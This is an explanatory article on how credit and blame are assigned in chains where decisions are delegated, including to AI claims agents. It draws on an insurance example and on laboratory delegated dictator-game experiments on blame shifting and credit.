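# Credit and blame in human oversight of decisions delegated to AI systems

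## What is an oversight chain, and how are credit and blame measured in it?

An oversight chain is a set of parties in which one delegates a decision, another makes it, and at least one more may check or stop it. Companies create such chains when they hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and ask an employee to watch over them. When the result is good or bad, other people have to judge who earned the thanks or the punishment. Economists have run laboratory experiments on delegated decisions since the early 2000s, with people in every role.

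A manager at an insurance company, for example, has the right to decide which claims the company pays. She delegates that right to an AI agent, a system that works through several steps by itself instead of only answering questions. The agent reads each claim and the policy behind it, then decides whether to pay. Its decision waits in a queue and takes effect unless a human reviewer blocks it.

The manager is the delegator, the party who has the right to decide and passes it on (economists say "principal"). The agent is the delegate, who receives that right. The reviewer is the overseer, who can review, correct or block what the delegate decides. Anyone who hands out credit or blame afterwards is an evaluator, so the customer, the manager's own boss and a juror would all count. That leaves the final decider, the party whose choice directly fixes the outcome, and here the role moves around.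 When the reviewer lets a refusal pass, the agent is both delegate and final decider. When he blocks the refusal and orders payment, he is both overseer and final decider. (One could also argue that a reviewer who looks at every case has in effect decided all of them, including the ones he waved through. The definitions don't settle this, and a good deal of the blame may hang on it.)

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that assigns tasks and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. The definition normally excludes hand-offs simple enough for an ordinary software subroutine.

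Some insurers already run such chains. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents split the work. Among other tasks, they check the customer's coverage, confirm that there was a storm, and look for fraud, and the last agent writes up the others' decisions. A human employee then decides on the payment. That makes the employee the final decider, at least formally, whereas the reviewer in the example above has only a veto. Other chains have no such step. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance in 2025.

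### Four things people call responsibility

An Allianz executive says of Nemo that "ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". That could mean that checking is the professional's job, that they deserve the blame for a bad refusal, or even that they have to pay for it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show that "responsible" has several meanings. Johnson reprints the story in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board, meaning that he had a duty to protect them. He got drunk every night and lost the ship. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, meaning that they caused the loss, but a court found him responsible, meaning that he was liable to a legal penalty.

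Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list to AI systems and attach conditions to each sense of responsibility. They use a test from legal theory that defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient to bring the outcome about. An outcome can have many causes on this test, and none has to be the main one. Having a role means having tasks or duties that come with a position. Liability is exposure to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. A party is morally responsible only if, besides causing the outcome, it was able to choose otherwise and was in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the party must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another.

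Credit and blame can go to four different parties. Suppose the agent misreads an exclusion in an insurance policy and refuses a valid claim for a flooded kitchen, and the reviewer lets the refusal through. His manager has given him 400 decisions a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each over eight hours, and he has told her twice that he can't read policies at that speed.

The agent's misreading caused the refusal, and so did the reviewer's silence, since the customer would have got her money if he had stepped in. Catching the error was the reviewer's task alone. But most of the blame plausibly belongs to the manager, who knew what the quota would do and could have changed it. The company owes the customer the money because its contract with her says so, regardless of who made the mistake. Porter and colleagues would add that the reviewer's task was badly assigned, since they hold that a role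 should be practically achievable for the person who has it. Their example of an unachievable role is a driver who must take over from a self-driving car in an instant.

Liability differs most from the rest. Johnson explains that under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make it safe. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can also be vicariously responsible, as employers often are for their employees, without having contributed to the harm.

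Accounts of delegation differ on what an AI delegate can take on. Porter and colleagues hold that it can only have tasks and cause things. It isn't a legal person, and they don't count it as a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They consider it illegitimate to talk of transferring moral responsibility to an AI system, and they suspect that such talk helps people and firms avoid their own. This view is hard to reconcile with a definition of delegation that includes a transfer of responsibility, unless "responsibility" there means little more than tasks. Customers may still blame the software, and experiments can measure whom people blame but not whom they ought to blame.

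### Ratings, percentages and points

The easiest way to measure blame is to ask people. Participants read a short story about a decision, then mark on a scale how much blame each character deserves. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) did this with stories about bail decisions involving either a human or an AI system, and asked about several kinds of responsibility separately. Participants attributed tasks, authority, power and obligation more to humans than to AI systems, but attributed causation, blame, praise and liability to both to a similar degree. This suggests that people distinguish between these kinds of responsibility when asked to, and only a questionnaire can measure them in that detail. A questionnaire can also measure blame for a party that has no money to lose.

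Ratings are a limited measure of blame because raters give up nothing by assigning it and have suffered no harm. Their answers also depend on which parties the questions mention. Participants in the bail study assigned little liability to anyone, and the researchers suspect that some participants thought no compensation was due, or that the court or the government should pay it.

A second approach makes evaluators divide 100% of the fault among the parties, as juries in many American states do when several people share the blame for an injury. Percentages show relative shares, which a court needs if it has to divide the damages. But they don't measure the total amount of blame, so a 50-50 split looks the same whether the fault was trivial or outrageous. They also force one party's share down whenever another's goes up, so an evaluator who thinks the manager and the reviewer are each entirely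 to blame can't record that view, as she could with separate ratings.

Economists mostly prefer to measure blame by what people do in games played for real money. Players hurt by a decision can pay to take money away from whoever they think deserves it. A player who gives up her own earnings to punish another is probably sincere, but exactly what she means by it is harder to determine and depends on the game.

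### The dictator game and its delegated version

In the basic dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to share with another player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything, so researchers can learn something about her sense of fairness, or her wish to look fair, from how much she gives away.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied delegation through a game with students in Zurich. Four players share 20 points. The dictator can choose a fair split, with 5 points for each player, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for herself and a second player and 1 point each for two receivers. She can also delegate the choice to the second player, who must then choose one of the same two splits herself. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time, so the unfair split paid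 27 francs each to the dictator and the second player and 3 francs to each receiver.

The computer then selects one of the two receivers, who may punish the other players by spending 1 point to take away up to 7 of their points in total, divided among them however she likes. After an unfair split a receiver has only 1 point, so to punish anyone she must give up everything she has earned in the game, though she keeps a separate fee of 10 francs for turning up.

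In the terms of the insurance example, the dictator is the delegator, and the second player is the delegate, who becomes the final decider once he has the choice. The receivers are both evaluators and victims. The game has no reviewer who could block the split after the second player has chosen it, so it involves delegation but not oversight.

Bartling and Fischbacher read the punishment points as a measure of whom the receivers hold responsible. This reading has decent support, since a measure of each player's responsibility predicted the points better than measures of unequal payoffs or unkind intentions did. But other things affect the points too. When the dictator herself chose the unfair split, 19 of 71 receivers punished neither her nor the second player. They may have thought her blameless, but it seems at least as likely that some of them wanted to keep their last point. In the same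 situation, receivers took an average of 0.75 points from the second player, who had made no choice, perhaps because his 9 points annoyed them. The price of punishing is also flat, so a receiver who has decided to punish pays no more to take seven points than to take one.

Rewards have the opposite problem. In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) ran the same game online with American students, but let the receivers give away up to 7 extra points instead of taking points away. Giving was free. The researchers reasoned that rewarding someone after a fair split already puts the receivers at a disadvantage, because it leaves them with fewer points than the others. Yet dictators who had personally chosen the unfair split still got 0.53 points on average, which can hardly be credit for the split. A reward in this game is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rewards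 in other situations.

Both teams collected the receivers' answers with the strategy method. In the delegated game, either the dictator or the delegate makes the choice, and the chosen split is either fair or unfair, so there are four possible situations. Each receiver says what she would do in all four before she learns which one occurred, and the computer then applies her answer for that situation. This gives researchers data even on situations that rarely come up, and lets them compare how the same person reacts to a dictator who chose and to one who delegated.

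People filling in a form about four possible outcomes may be less angry than people who have just been treated unfairly. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons between this strategy method and the direct-response method, in which players respond only to what happened. Sixteen found no difference, which is fairly reassuring about patterns such as who gets punished more than whom. The other thirteen gave less clear results, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of a punishment. The two teams also treated the delegates differently. Argenton and colleagues had delegates choose a split before they knew whether they would get the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher asked only delegates who had received it, because they wanted a delegate to be as certain as the dictator that his choice would count.

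### Why delegate at all?

People mostly delegate decisions for ordinary reasons. The delegate's time may be cheaper, or the delegate may know more or be better at the job. Allianz's food claims could take four days or more after a storm because its staff were busy with bigger losses, and software doesn't have that problem. Delegation can also work as a commitment. A manager who finds it hard to say no to old customers may do well to leave those decisions to somebody who finds it easier.

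Bartling and Fischbacher designed their game to remove the usual reasons for delegating. The second player knows nothing the dictator doesn't, saves her almost no work, and gains from the same split as she does. If dictators delegate more when receivers can punish, they are probably trying to escape the punishment. Some businesses openly offer to take the blame for their clients' decisions. The paper cites a consulting firm that offered troubled companies temporary executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the next permanent boss would not be blamed for them.

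The idea is an old one. Machiavelli, in *The Prince*, admired the way the founder of the French kingdom had dealt with a quarrel between nobles and commoners. A king who favoured either side would earn the reproach of the other, so he set up the parliament as an arbiter that could restrain the nobles without any reproach to him. Machiavelli drew a general rule from this: princes should leave the acts that bring reproach to others and keep the acts of grace for themselves. An insurance manager who followed it would let the AI agent send the refusals and sign the generous payouts herself. (Allianz's Australian system runs closer to the reverse, since Allianz says that potential rejections go to experienced human claims handlers.)

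Argenton and colleagues split Machiavelli's rule into two claims that the delegated dictator game can test. The blame hypothesis is that after an unfair split, receivers punish a dictator who delegated the choice less than one who made it herself. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments support this hypothesis, as receivers directed most of their punishment at whoever made the final choice. The credit hypothesis is that after a fair split, receivers reward a dictator who made the choice herself more than one who delegated it. This could easily be false even if the blame hypothesis is true. Earlier experiments had found that people punish bad behaviour more readily than they reward good behaviour, and political scientists often argue that politicians have much more to gain from avoiding blame than from claiming credit.

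## Who is blamed when a delegated decision turns out badly?

The Zurich results supported the blame hypothesis. Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split herself. When she delegated and the delegate chose that same split, they took only 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from him. The delegate therefore lost nearly as many points as a dictator who had acted alone, and the dictator who delegated received about a quarter of their combined punishment.

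Envy can't explain the switch, because the dictator and the second player have 9 points each whoever chooses the unfair split. When the dictator chose it herself, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from her and none from the second player. After delegation, the large majority of those who punished took more from the delegate than from the dictator. Receivers also didn't object to delegation itself. When the delegate chose the fair split, the dictator lost 0.24 points, about the same as the 0.19 she lost when she chose it herself.

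### A die, a restricted dictator and ten rounds

Bartling and Fischbacher ran three more versions of the game to find out when blame moves and when it stays put. These are the average points that receivers took after an unfair split:

| Version | From a dictator who chose it | From a dictator who delegated | From the second player after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
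| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Dictator can't choose the unfair split | not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

In the first variant, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Everyone knew those odds. They matched the share of delegates who had chosen unfairly in the main game, though the players didn't know that. A dictator who delegated thus exposed the receivers to the same risk in both versions, but she lost more than twice as much when the die was unfair as when a person was. Theories on which people punish bad intentions have trouble with this, since her intention should look about equally bad either way. (People in a separate session guessed that 34% of delegates would choose unfairly, so mistaken beliefs about the odds probably don't account for the gap.)

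The obvious explanation is that nobody else was left to blame. But the dictator lost fewer points by rolling the die than by choosing the unfair split, and the total taken from her and the second player fell from 4.99 points to 3.66. Some of the blame therefore seems to have disappeared instead of moving to another player. In the main game, the total hardly changed when the dictator delegated, because the delegate lost about as many points as she was spared.

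The second variant let the dictator choose the fair split or delegate to the second player, but not choose the unfair split herself, so delegating was now her least kind option. Receivers still took only 1.53 points from her when she delegated, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1.31. They took a little over a point less from the delegate. Limiting the dictator's options therefore helped the delegate more clearly than it hurt the dictator.

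Receivers kept punishing mainly the delegates even over repeated play, which might have taught them to resent delegation. Another 96 students played the game for ten rounds, with fixed roles but new groups each round, at a sixth of the usual money per point. The punishment showed no trend over the rounds.

### Why delegation paid

Dictators delegated more often when receivers could punish (20 of 36, or 56%) than when they could not (6 of 35, or 17%), as one would expect if dictators were trying to escape punishment. The groups were small, but a difference this large would rarely come up by chance.

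Delegating was also the most profitable choice. A dictator who chose the split herself could expect to keep 4.80 points after punishment if it was fair and 4.73 if it was unfair, so she gained nothing by openly choosing the unfair one. If she delegated, she could expect to keep 5.93. Of the 20 delegates, 8 chose the unfair split, which gave a dictator who delegated a 40% chance of keeping 7.69 points (9 minus 1.31 in punishment) and a 60% chance of keeping 4.76 (5 minus 0.24). Even if her delegate chose the fair split, she kept about as much as if she had chosen it herself.

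After punishment, the delegate kept about 5.04 points on average if he chose the unfair split and 4.80 if he chose the fair one. Choosing the unfair split therefore gained him only about a quarter of a point, while it gained the dictator almost three points.

Dictators in the ten-round version seem to have noticed that delegating earned them more, since they delegated 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five. But the advantage of delegating over open unfairness was smaller in this version, at 6.08 points against 5.82, and could have been due to chance.

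Avoiding punishment can't be the only reason for delegating, because six dictators delegated even when nobody could punish them. Choosing the unfair split themselves would have guaranteed them the 9 points, whereas a delegate might have chosen the fair split. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that such dictators wanted the money without having to see themselves as greedy. If so, delegation can help people avoid self-blame as well as blame from others.

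Delegation apparently did not hurt the receivers much in this experiment. With punishment available, 63% of groups ended up with the fair split when delegation was impossible and 61% when it was possible. Most delegates were fair, perhaps because they expected to be blamed otherwise. Bartling and Fischbacher contrast their work with a 2010 experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation made outcomes less fair. The 2010 paper's explanation is that the dictator feels less responsible after delegating, and the delegate feels that he is only following orders.

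### When the delegator stays in control

A delegate in the main Zurich game was free to choose the fair split, but real delegators often give their delegates much less choice. For example, an insurance manager might formally let a junior employee decide a claim after setting a budget that makes refusal almost certain.

In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) built a game in which the first player could keep nearly all the control. She owns the right to split $10 with a receiver who has nothing. She can split the money herself or sell the right to an intermediary, who has $5 of his own and can't refuse. The intermediary then splits the $10, but has to keep at least the price he paid. Finally, a fourth player with no stake in the split can punish the first player, but not the intermediary, by taking money from her.

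If the first player sells the right for $10, the intermediary has nothing left to decide. He keeps the $10 to cover his costs and the receiver gets nothing, just as if the first player had kept the money. Punishers still took less from first players who sold the right for $10 ($4.30) than from those who kept the $10 ($5.22). The reduction was 18%, compared with 69% for the dictators in Zurich who delegated. A smaller reduction makes sense because the first player had fixed the result and the punishers could punish no one else. The reduction almost disappeared when first players took less. Those who made $7 lost about $2 whether or not they sold the right.

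The punishers cared much more about how much the first player made than about how much the receiver got. When she sold the right for $5 and the intermediary then kept the whole $10, the receiver got nothing, but the first player lost only $1.27 in punishment. Coffman concludes that people judge an act more by how fair its direct consequences are than by how fair the act is overall. If so, an intermediary protects the delegator from punishment by adding a step between her and the harm.

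I wouldn't be a stretch to suspect the word "sell", since it makes the arrangement sound like ordinary business.

 Coffman tested this with two other versions. In one, where the money changed hands by taking instead of selling, using a third party made no significant difference. In the other, the intermediary had to take the money from the receiver and pass it to the first player. There the punishment for ending up with $10 fell from $7.67 to $6.38, but only 24 people took part and the results for smaller amounts were mixed. A powerless go-between seems to give a delegator some protection, some of the time. (Subjects who had sold the right themselves, or were about to, were also more lenient towards others who sold it.)

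In another variation on the Zurich game, the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits, so a dictator who delegated made a fair result impossible. Receivers still took less from her than from a dictator who picked an unfair split herself, and she earned more. They also took more from the delegate than from a second player whose dictator had made the choice, even though the delegate couldn't choose a fair split. The delegate avoided this extra punishment only when he could do nothing but start a random draw between the two splits.

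Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, counts this among the main results of the field, but doubts that dictator games measure blame. Researchers assume that players find an unequal split immoral and that taking money away from someone is a punishment, but the players may see neither that way. Hill therefore measured blame directly, by having participants read stories in which a legislature either made a policy itself or left it to an administrative agency, then rate how blameworthy the legislature and the agency were. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it had delegated, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

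Hill's objection has some force, but it doesn't explain why receivers in Zurich changed whom they targeted when someone else made the choice. His own method has the usual weakness of ratings, which is that raters give up nothing to make them. The two methods have very different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the effect is real. It also gives less reason to hope that evaluators will look past a delegation and consider who was really in control.

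### Deciding, carrying out and announcing

In a dictator game, the player who chooses the split also carries it out. In companies, one party often decides and another does the work. Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues studied blame in such cases in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, using a story based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a huge oil spill. In the story, one company made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, a second installed it, and a third owned it. The 144 participants rated each company's blame from 0 to 100. They gave the decider an average of 79, the installer 61 and the owner 46.

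Participants also divided the blame among the three, giving 44% to the decider, 32% to the installer and 22% to the owner. An American judge had given 67% to BP (the oil company in the decider's position), 30% to Halliburton (the installer) and 3% to Transocean (the owner). Participants and the judge ranked the three in the same order, but participants had far less information than the court, and some may have known about the ruling.

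However, the story doesn't cleanly separate blame for making a decision from blame for carrying it out. The company that made the decision also failed to trigger a safety device that would have prevented the spill, so some of its extra blame could easily be for that failure.

Two further experiments described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme that harms the environment, and a vice president who carries it out. In the first, with 56 participants, the two men scored almost the same for responsibility (78 and 77 out of 100, averaging blame and intent). But the vice president had brought the idea to the chairman, so participants may have seen him as a decision-maker too. Gantman and colleagues then rewrote the story so that the programme was the chairman's own idea. With 164 participants, the chairman scored 73 and the vice president 64. People evidently still blame someone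 for carrying out a decision that another person made.

Intentions also matter. Gantman and colleagues describe a study by Phillips and Shaw in which a government causes a food shortage and hungry workers then attack a village. Participants blamed the government more than the workers if it had caused the shortage to provoke the attack, but more of the blame went to the workers if it hadn't meant to. A delegator who deliberately steers her delegate towards a bad result may therefore keep more of the blame than one who merely lets it happen, if evaluators learn of her intent.

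A decision maker can also keep the decision and delegate only its announcement. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, tested this with 868 participants in Spain, using almost the same splits as in Zurich but in euros. The decision maker always chose the split, and then either she or a spokesperson told the receivers, using one of two prepared messages. One expressed regret, and the other said that the decision maker needed the money and that the receivers would have done the same. A receiver could pay €1 to take up to €3.50 each from the decision maker and the spokesperson.

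In the treatments that let receivers punish the decision maker and the spokesperson separately, 45% of receivers punished somebody after an unfair split when the decision maker announced it herself, and 66% did when the spokesperson announced it. The spokesperson made no significant difference when receivers had to take the same amount from both, so that neither could shift blame to the other.

The difference in punishment came from the message. Spokespersons were much more likely than decision makers to choose a message of regret, and 70% of receivers punished after a message of regret, compared with 44% after a message of need. Among receivers who heard the same message, who delivered it made no significant difference. Garofalo and Rott think that receivers saw the regret as an attempt to avoid blame. That fits the lack of any effect when blame couldn't be shifted, but it is hard to be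 sure, since only eight receivers in the separate-punishment treatments got a message of regret from the decision maker herself.

Spokespersons also lost €1.14 on average after unfair splits, compared with €1.58 for decision makers, even though the spokespersons had decided nothing. The rules may partly explain this. In Zurich, a receiver who took points from an innocent player had fewer left to take from the guilty one. In Spain, each player had a separate limit, so a receiver who had paid her euro could also punish the spokesperson at no further cost. Either way, the decision maker gained nothing by staying silent. Decision makers in these experiments had to give up the choice, or at least appear to, in order to shift blame.

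### Why the delegator keeps some of the blame

Receivers took 1.31 points from dictators who delegated, but they also took 0.75 from second players who had chosen nothing, so some of the dictators' loss had little to do with delegation. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute the remaining difference of about half a point to the dictator's failure to secure the fair split when he could have. A second player who never gets the decision has no such opportunity.

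This is a sensible ground for blame, and it resembles how people talk about negligent managers. But it can't be all that receivers had in mind. A dictator who delegates passes up the certain fair split whatever her delegate goes on to do, yet she lost 1.31 points if he was unfair and only 0.24 if he was fair. The die makes the point even more clearly. Dictators who rolled it lost 2.98 points after an unlucky roll and 0.56 after a lucky one, for exactly the same decision at exactly the same odds. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew. (One could defend the receivers on the principle that there is nothing to punish where nobody was harmed, and Bartling and Fischbacher build that principle into their formula for responsibility.)

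The case where the delegate had only two unfair options also fits their explanation poorly. The dictator had removed any chance of a fair outcome, which is worse than neglecting one, yet receivers punished her less than if she had made the unfair choice herself. Receivers seem to give some weight to the missed opportunity, but much more to who made the visible choice.

Even the rule that the last choice attracts the blame may depend on the setting. In a 2015 experiment by Bartling and colleagues, three people chose in turn between an equal and an unequal split for their group, and the person whose choice settled the matter drew the most punishment. Kraus (2026) repeated the experiment with 270 participants in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, but preselected one of the two splits and, in some sessions, made the students with better school grades the decision makers.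 In this version, the strongest motive for punishing someone was that they had been the first to choose the unequal split.

This finding does not overturn the Zurich result, because it concerns three people deciding in turn rather than a delegator and a delegate. It does suggest that a delegator is least exposed to blame when she leaves the question open for the delegate to decide. If an insurance manager tells her staff to refuse more claims, evaluators may blame her for prompting the refusals, even though somebody else makes each one.

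### Strangers with equal knowledge

All these games involved small sums of money, and most of the players were students. People who have suffered serious harm may be angrier than someone who has missed out on 12 francs, and may look harder for everyone who contributed to the harm. The stories about oil spills and legislatures describe larger harms, but those harms are imaginary.

The Zurich players were also anonymous, and even in the ten-round version they met new partners each time, so a dictator who always delegated could never get a reputation for it. In an office, people notice when the boss leaves every unpleasant decision to her deputy, and delegating would probably shift less blame the tenth time she did it with the same colleagues.

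The dictator and her delegate did not differ in expertise, so she had no respectable reason to delegate, and receivers could reasonably suspect her motives. A hospital director who leaves a diagnosis to a specialist has a good reason, so evaluators may blame her even less if the diagnosis is wrong. But she also hired the specialist and set his workload, whereas the dictators couldn't choose their delegates, instruct them or check their work. Evaluators may blame real delegators for doing any of those things badly.

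People may also blame a delegator more for having a higher rank. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Why the boss always gets the blame* describes an experiment by researchers in Bochum and Cologne on how people judge employees and their superiors. They found that social status had an important effect on who got the praise and the blame, whereas earlier work had emphasised each person's influence on the situation. The dictators in Zurich got their role at random and had no authority over anyone, so a chief executive who delegates a decision that goes badly would probably keep more than a quarter of the blame.

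## Who gets the credit when a delegated decision turns out well?

Dictators who delegate lose credit much as they shed blame. When Argenton and colleagues replaced punishments with rewards in the Zurich game, receivers gave an average of 3.24 points to a dictator who chose the fair split herself, but 2.13, about a third less, if her delegate chose it. The second player, to whom she could delegate, got 3.16 points when he made the fair choice and 2.05 when the dictator made it. All four players had 5 points before rewards in either case, so these results support the main prediction of the credit hypothesis.

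The two players' rewards added up to 5.29 points in both cases, so delegation moved credit from one to the other without reducing it. About 200 people played each version of the game, half of them as receivers. *Shifting the reward for kind delegation* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2020), the experiment's public registration, lists this comparison as the main outcome, so the researchers probably didn't choose it after seeing the results.

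It is less clear whether delegators got any credit for delegating. When her delegate was fair, the dictator got 2.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.05 that a second player got for standing by while the dictator was fair. Argenton and colleagues still think receivers held the delegating dictator partly responsible. Delegators seem to attract blame a little more readily than credit. In an online version of the punishment game, receivers took 1.00 points from a dictator whose delegate was unfair and 0.64 from a second player who'd had no say, a statistically significant difference.

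These are the average rewards in all the versions that allowed them:

| Version and who chose | Dictator, fair split | Second player, fair split | Dictator, unfair split | Second player, unfair split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main game, dictator | 3.24 | 2.05 | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| Main game, delegate | 2.13 | 3.16 | 1.67 | 0.57 |
| No delegation, dictator | 3.36 | 2.28 | 0.63 | 2.45 |
| Die version, dictator | 3.01 | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.87 |
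| Die version, die | 2.76 | 2.56 | 1.24 | 1.79 |
| Restricted version, dictator | not possible | not possible | 0.59 | 2.01 |
| Restricted version, delegate | 2.78 | 3.10 | 2.36 | 0.81 |

### A lucky die and a dictator who can't be fair

In the die version, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 66% chance of producing the fair split, the same rate at which human delegates had chosen it. Receivers gave her 2.76 points when the die produced the fair split and 3.01 when she chose it herself, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave her 1.24 points when the die produced the unfair split and 1.01 when she chose it herself, so delegating didn't clearly help her there either. In Zurich, by contrast, dictators who rolled the die were punished over a third less than those who chose the unfair split themselves.

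Argenton and colleagues conclude that a die doesn't dilute the dictator's responsibility the way a human delegate does, but there is some room for doubt. After a lucky roll, receivers also gave 2.56 points to the second player, who had nothing to do with the outcome, and the dictator received only 0.20 points more than he did. When the dictator chose the fair split herself, she received 1.12 points more than he did. Receivers may have felt generous after a lucky roll and rewarded everybody.

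The restricted version reverses its Zurich counterpart. The dictator could only choose the unfair split or delegate, so delegating was her only kind option, and receivers took this into account. They gave her 2.78 points when the delegate chose the fair split, compared with 2.13 in the main game, and 2.36 when the delegate chose the unfair split, compared with 1.67. The evidence for the second increase is weaker.

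In Zurich, the restricted dictator, whose least kind option was to delegate, was less able to shift blame than the dictator in the main game, but Bartling and Fischbacher describe the effect as small. On this narrow point, people seem readier to credit a kind delegation than to blame an unkind one, the opposite of what one would expect if people always gave blame more readily than credit.

### Rewards for doing nothing

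The theory behind the experiment gives credit only to players who made a fair outcome more likely, so it predicts no rewards after an unfair split. About half of the receivers gave something anyway, and the player who hadn't made the choice got the most. When the dictator chose the unfair split, she got 0.53 points and the second player, who had done nothing, got 1.67. When the dictator delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, the dictator got 1.67 points and the delegate got 0.57.

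The usual theories of fairness don't explain why a receiver would give points to a bystander. A receiver who dislikes inequality has no reason to give points to a bystander who already has 9 when she has 1. A receiver who returns kindness for kindness has no reason to either, because the bystander did nothing kind.

Argenton and colleagues suggest that receivers had a normal level of reward in mind and adjusted up or down from it. Receivers could punish someone in this game only by giving less than normal. The researchers take 1.91 points, the average reward of a second player who had no say, as a possible normal level. Relative to that level, a dictator who chose the fair split gained about 1.3 points and one who chose the unfair split lost about 1.4. A dictator who delegated gained or lost only about 0.2. On this measure, credit and blame look about equal in size, and delegation removes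 most of both.

If this reading is right, a second player with no say should get roughly the same reward whether the dictator was fair or unfair. His rewards were mostly similar, at 2.05 and 1.67 points respectively in the main game, 2.28 and 2.45 when nobody could delegate, and 1.89 and 1.87 in the die version, and the differences had no consistent direction. These results are decent support for some kind of baseline, though the 2.56 points he got after a lucky roll fit less well.

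A bigger problem is that about half of the receivers gave nothing to either player after an unfair split. If half gave nothing, the other half must have given the bystander over 3 points on average to produce a mean of 1.67. Hardly anyone may have had a normal reward of 1.9 in mind, and the figure could just be a blend of stingy people and generous ones. (It is also possible that the stingy half wanted to punish both players.)

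The symmetry between credit and blame also depends on the choice of baseline. Argenton and colleagues mention a reasonable alternative of 2.36 points, the second player's average when delegation was impossible. Measured from that level, the fair dictator in the main game gained 0.88 points and the unfair one lost 1.83, so blame was about twice as large as credit. They are right that changing the baseline doesn't change the main directions, but it does change the sizes, and the claim of symmetry depends on the sizes. They call their choice of baseline speculative and say they didn't design the experiment to test it.

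### Why dictators didn't keep the decision

If dictators lose credit by delegating, they should delegate less when they can be rewarded. Instead, about 10% delegated when rewards were not possible and 16% when they were. With only about 50 dictators in each version, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Few dictators delegated to begin with, so the rate couldn't fall far. Delegating also brought them less credit without reducing their earnings. Including rewards, a dictator could expect 8.24 points from choosing the fair split and about 8.31 from delegating. Delegating paid slightly more because a third of delegates chose the unfair split, which left the dictator with 9 points plus a bystander's reward. Choosing the unfair split openly was worth 9.53 points, so a dictator who wanted as much money as possible would have done that.

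Most dictators weren't trying to earn as much as possible. When nobody could delegate, 72% chose the fair split. In the restricted version, where delegating was the only way to get a fair split, 72% delegated. In the main game, 69% either chose the fair split or delegated. Argenton and colleagues point out that this is what one would see if most people who delegate would otherwise have chosen the fair split. Such people may not be thinking much about credit or blame.

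The threat of punishment didn't lead to more delegation online either. Only 12% of dictators delegated when receivers could punish, whereas in Zurich the same threat had roughly tripled delegation. Receivers still punished mainly the final decider, but much more mildly. They took 1.96 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split, less than half as much as in Zurich. On average, she would have kept about 7.0 points by being openly unfair, 5.6 by delegating and 4.9 by being fair. In Zurich, delegating had been the most profitable choice. The researchers note that the Covid-19 pandemic may have affected how people behaved in their sessions, which they ran in June 2020.

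People evidently assign credit and blame to whoever chose, then, but it is much less certain that delegators plan around this.

### When the delegate can do more good

Delegates in these games have no special abilities, so a dictator who delegates does nothing useful for the receivers. In *Naïve Responses to Kind Delegation*, Eisenkopf and Fischbacher (2015) gave delegators a better reason to delegate. A first investor could leave everyone with 10 points, or give up 10 points of her own and 10 of a second investor's so that a third player, the trustee, received a larger sum. She could also delegate the choice to the second investor, whose transfer might be worth more or less to the trustee than hers. The trustee could then reward either investor, who received five points for each point the trustee gave up.

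The trustees therefore had to pay for their rewards, unlike the receivers in the online game. An earlier version of the paper, *Doing well by doing good* (2011), by Eisenkopf and Fischbacher, reports the results for 30 trustees, each of whom played five games with different sums:

| Trustee's payout if first investor transfers | Payout if second investor transfers | Reward to first investor for her own transfer | Reward to first investor for the second's transfer | First investors who delegated |
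|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.13 | 3.97 | 53% |
| 30 | 50 | 3.27 | 3.90 | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 4.90 | 3.63 | 23% |
| 50 | 90 | 4.57 | 6.10 | 67% |
| 50 | 10 | 4.57 | 1.27 | 10% |

When both transfers were worth 50 points, a first investor who delegated got about three quarters of the reward she would have got by acting herself. The second investor got 4.40 points for making the transfer and 2.93 for standing by. As in the online game, the trustees rewarded both but favoured whoever had decided.

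Trustees rewarded the first investor more for delegating when the second investor could give them much more. This was apparently because they received more money, and had little to do with whether delegating was wise. They gave the first investor nearly the same reward for a delegated transfer of 50 points whether her own transfer would have been worth 10, 30 or 50, though delegating was her kindest option in the first case and not in the last. They also didn't significantly reduce her reward for transferring 50 herself when she could have let the second investor transfer 90. If she delegated and the second investor then gave nothing, she received less than a point, about the same as if she had refused to give anything herself.

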